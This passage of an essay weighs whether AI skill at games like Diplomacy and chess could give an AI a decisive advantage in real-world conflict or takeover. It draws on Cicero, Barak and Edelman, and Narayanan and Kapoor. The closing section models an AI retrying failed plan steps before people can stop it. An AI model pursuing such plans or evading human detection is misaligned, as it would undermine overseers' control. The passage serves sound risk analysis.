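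π(a) ∝ τ(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ)

Here τ(a) is the probability that a human would choose order a, Q(a) is the order's estimated value, and λ sets how closely the policy stays to human play. Suppose people choose order A 80% of the time and order B 20%, and the estimated values are 0.3 for A and 0.5 for B. The policy picks B about 23% of the time with λ at 1, and about 65% of the time with λ at 0.1. A higher λ keeps Cicero's play understandable to its allies but makes less use of its value estimates.

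In 40 anonymous online games of Diplomacy against 82 people, Cicero averaged 25.8% of the available points, more than twice its opponents' average. It ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game. This is a strong result in a game that depends on alliances, but it isn't strictly superhuman, because Meta didn't show that Cicero could beat the best players.

It's also unclear how much of Cicero's success came from persuasion. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan et al., 2024) studied two dozen more games between people and Cicero, and found that Cicero consistently outplayed the humans, mainly through strategy, but had difficulty with deception and persuasion. A player can apparently do well at Diplomacy by being a useful ally with excellent tactics, without being especially good at changing people's minds.

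Several features of the game helped Cicero. Its developers could train it on about 40,000 earlier games that included messages. Nearly everything worth discussing could be expressed as orders for units on a map, so the planner could specify exactly what the language model's messages should request. Turns were short, and players couldn't look into one another's past or call on anyone outside the game. They also didn't know that one of them was a program. In a real conflict, people might refuse to ally with an AI, or unite against it, simply because it was an AI.

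Today's language models are much stronger than the one in Cicero, so Cicero's weakness at persuasion is weak evidence of how persuasive they are. Diplomacy also can't show whether people would give an AI lasting power over things they care about more than the result of a game.

### Does greater skill pay off in long-term strategy?

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over by playing “3-dimensional chess”*, Barak and Edelman (2022) accept that AI may become much better than people at many skills, but they doubt that this would give it a decisive advantage in long-term strategy. Their example of work with long-term goals is leading a company or country, where nobody can judge a plan with confidence until someone has carried it out. Designing a bridge has a short-term goal in their sense, because engineers can test the design on its own merits.

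Barak and Edelman argue that extra skill brings less and less benefit as plans reach further into the future. In weather forecasting, for example, a sophisticated model predicts tomorrow's weather far better than a simple one, but for a date far enough ahead, neither does much better than the seasonal average. They expect the same in business and politics, where many people react to one another unpredictably.

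They support this with data on Swedish men who took a cognitive test when they entered the army. The average score was about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean for doctors, 0.85 for heads of companies with at least 250 employees, and 0.6 for mayors. They argue that if quick processing of information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the very top of the range. But people also become leaders through ambition, connections and luck, so the averages don't show how much a given leader would gain from being more able. The data also don't cover abilities far above the human range.

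Another of their arguments concerns training. If each step has some chance q of leading to a dead end, the chance of getting through H steps to a useful reward is

(1 − q)^H

If each step of a plan has a 1% risk of failure, the chance of completing the plan without a failure is 37% for 100 steps but only about 0.004% for 1,000. Barak and Edelman say that AlphaZero mostly avoided this problem because chess has few legal moves and allows a player to return to an earlier position and try something else. Their 2022 claim that reinforcement learning had had little success outside games and similar settings was fair at the time. Reinforcement learning has since worked on mathematics and programming, but attempts in both fields can be checked often and are easy to repeat, so these successes don't contradict the argument about long plans that nobody can test.

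But winning may not require long plans. A chess engine can't calculate to the end of most games, but it can win by picking slightly better moves than its opponent, turn after turn. In *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a parable about chess, a player underestimates how such differences add up. He reasons that an opponent with three times his experience might be only 10% better at using a knight fork, and so can't be much stronger overall.

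Suppose two sides meet in a long series of equally important exchanges, and one has a 55% chance of winning each. The table shows how often that side wins most of them.

| Number of exchanges | Chance of winning the majority |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 101 | about 84% |
| 1,001 | about 99.9% |

An AI could therefore gain a large advantage from short-term skill even if nobody can forecast politics ten years ahead. The calculation assumes that the exchanges are independent and that the weaker side never adapts. A conflict decided by two or three big events is closer to the first row, where the luckier side often wins.

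Another answer, from Barak and Edelman, is that people would have AI too. They say the relevant contest is between an AI with long-term goals and humans assisted by AI systems with short-term goals. They imagine one firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers, and another run entirely by AI, and expect the all-AI firm to have little advantage.

*ai is not normal technology*, a 2026 essay, says that Kasparov promoted chess contests between teams of a human and a computer after losing to Deep Blue, and that he still defended such teams in 2017, although the human had stopped adding anything around 2013. If the same happened in business, a chief executive who insisted on reviewing every decision would only slow the firm down. But a human who adds no skill can still set the firm's goals. Whether human-led teams could compete depends on two conditions that chess doesn't test, which are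 whether their AI systems are about as capable as the opponent and whether those systems reliably work for the people using them.

### How much room there is above human performance

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, and that superhuman performance has limits outside games. In his slides, Narayanan concludes that "most tasks aren't like chess" and distinguishes three kinds of limits on performance. In chess, people are limited by how much they can calculate, so computers can far surpass them. In writing, he sees intrinsic limits, since there may be little room to improve on the best human work. Medical research is limited by missing knowledge, which has to come from experiments.

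Forecasting shows how an intrinsic limit works. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it didn't. Lower is better. Suppose an event really has a 70% chance of happening. A perfect forecaster says 70% and has an expected score of

0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21

A forecaster who says 60% has an expected score of 0.22. Without more information about the event, even the most intelligent forecaster can't get an expected score below 0.21, so a perfect forecaster does only slightly better than a decent one.

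Narayanan and Kapoor made the testable prediction that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, particularly if the people worked in teams with simple tools. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

In 2025, *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* found that the best language models still fell short of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in past forecasting tournaments. The gap has narrowed since. *ai is not normal technology* cites a projection by the Forecasting Research Institute that models will match superforecasters by mid-2027. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that an AI system from the company Preseen came third in a recent Metaculus Cup, behind two humans, though the contest had only about fifty questions and luck always plays a large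 part.

These results show that AI is catching up with the best human forecasters, but that doesn't yet contradict the prediction. If there is a ceiling just above the best humans, AI systems should reach roughly their level and then improve very little, whereas if Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong, the systems should keep improving well past it. The next few years of tournaments should help show which is right. Even a system that was only as accurate as the best humans might be very useful in a conflict if it could answer thousands of questions an hour, though forecasting an election is much easier than winning one.

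*AI is not normal technology* cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than human debaters most of the time. This challenges the idea that people are already near the limit of persuasiveness. But it isn't a direct test of the prediction, because changing your mind in a debate usually has no consequences for you.

A lack of knowledge is probably the hardest limit for an AI to overcome by thinking. *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* argues that knowledge matters at least as much as computing power for tasks like inventing a technology or running an organization, and that one kind of knowledge can't simply replace another. *ai is not normal technology* counters with the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which greatly improved on earlier methods. AlphaFold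 does show that people can be far from the limit of what is possible without knowing it. But it learned from more than 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had determined over decades, and researchers could check its predictions against new ones. In fields without such a collection, somebody has to do the experiments to produce the data first.

The boundary between tasks that resemble chess and tasks that don't may also be moving. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* argues that more problems are starting to look like chess as AI systems combine intuitive judgement with fast computation. When the essay appeared, the latest models could solve about a quarter of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In September 2026, QbitAI reported that Epoch AI had declared the hardest part of the set saturated. Mathematics, like games, has precise rules and checkable answers,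 so this progress is less informative about politics. But it is a good reason not to assume that AI won't become superhuman at a task just because it is bad at it now.

### Could retraining replace transfer?

There is a strong argument that dominance in the real world doesn't require one set of weights that can carry skill from one domain to another. A person with a computer can open a different program for each job, and an AI could do the same. A general planner could decide what skill it needs, then train a specialist or call on one it already has. AlphaZero started shogi with new weights, which took only hours to train.

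Coding agents have already built strong Connect Four players in an afternoon, and general models that play a game badly can write software that plays it well. Some retraining may also be unnecessary, since GPT-6 Astra learned the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 from its own notes, without changes to its weights. The fact that a chess engine can only play chess is therefore weak evidence that an AI able to build new engines as needed would be similarly limited.

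A specialist system still needs something to practise on. Fast computers can shorten AlphaZero's training from hours to minutes, but they can't supply rules that nobody has written down. Without a simulator, the specialist has to learn from records or real attempts. Records describe how people behaved before anyone used the new strategy against them, and real attempts take as long as the world takes to respond. An AI could build its own simulator of a government or an army, but it would need a way to find the simulator's errors, because even a very small error in the rules can ruin a strategy that depends on it.

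It also requires a competent planner. The planner, human or machine, must identify which skills will matter, give each specialist the right goal, and recognize when a specialist's advice no longer applies. Adding excellent specialists doesn't remove the need for this judgement, which is the skill that games offer the least practice in. The system would still need broad skill, but in the planner instead of in each specialist. Large general models are a more plausible source of that skill than game engines.

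Finally, the planner has to combine the specialists in a conflict that it can't rehearse from start to finish. Suppose a plan has ten steps, and each succeeds 95% of the time. If any failure ends the attempt, the whole plan works with probability

0.95^10 ≈ 60%

If the AI can retry each failed step once, and the attempts are independent, each step succeeds 99.75% of the time and the plan works about 97.5% of the time. The danger from such a system therefore depends a lot on whether people notice the first failure and can stop the second attempt.
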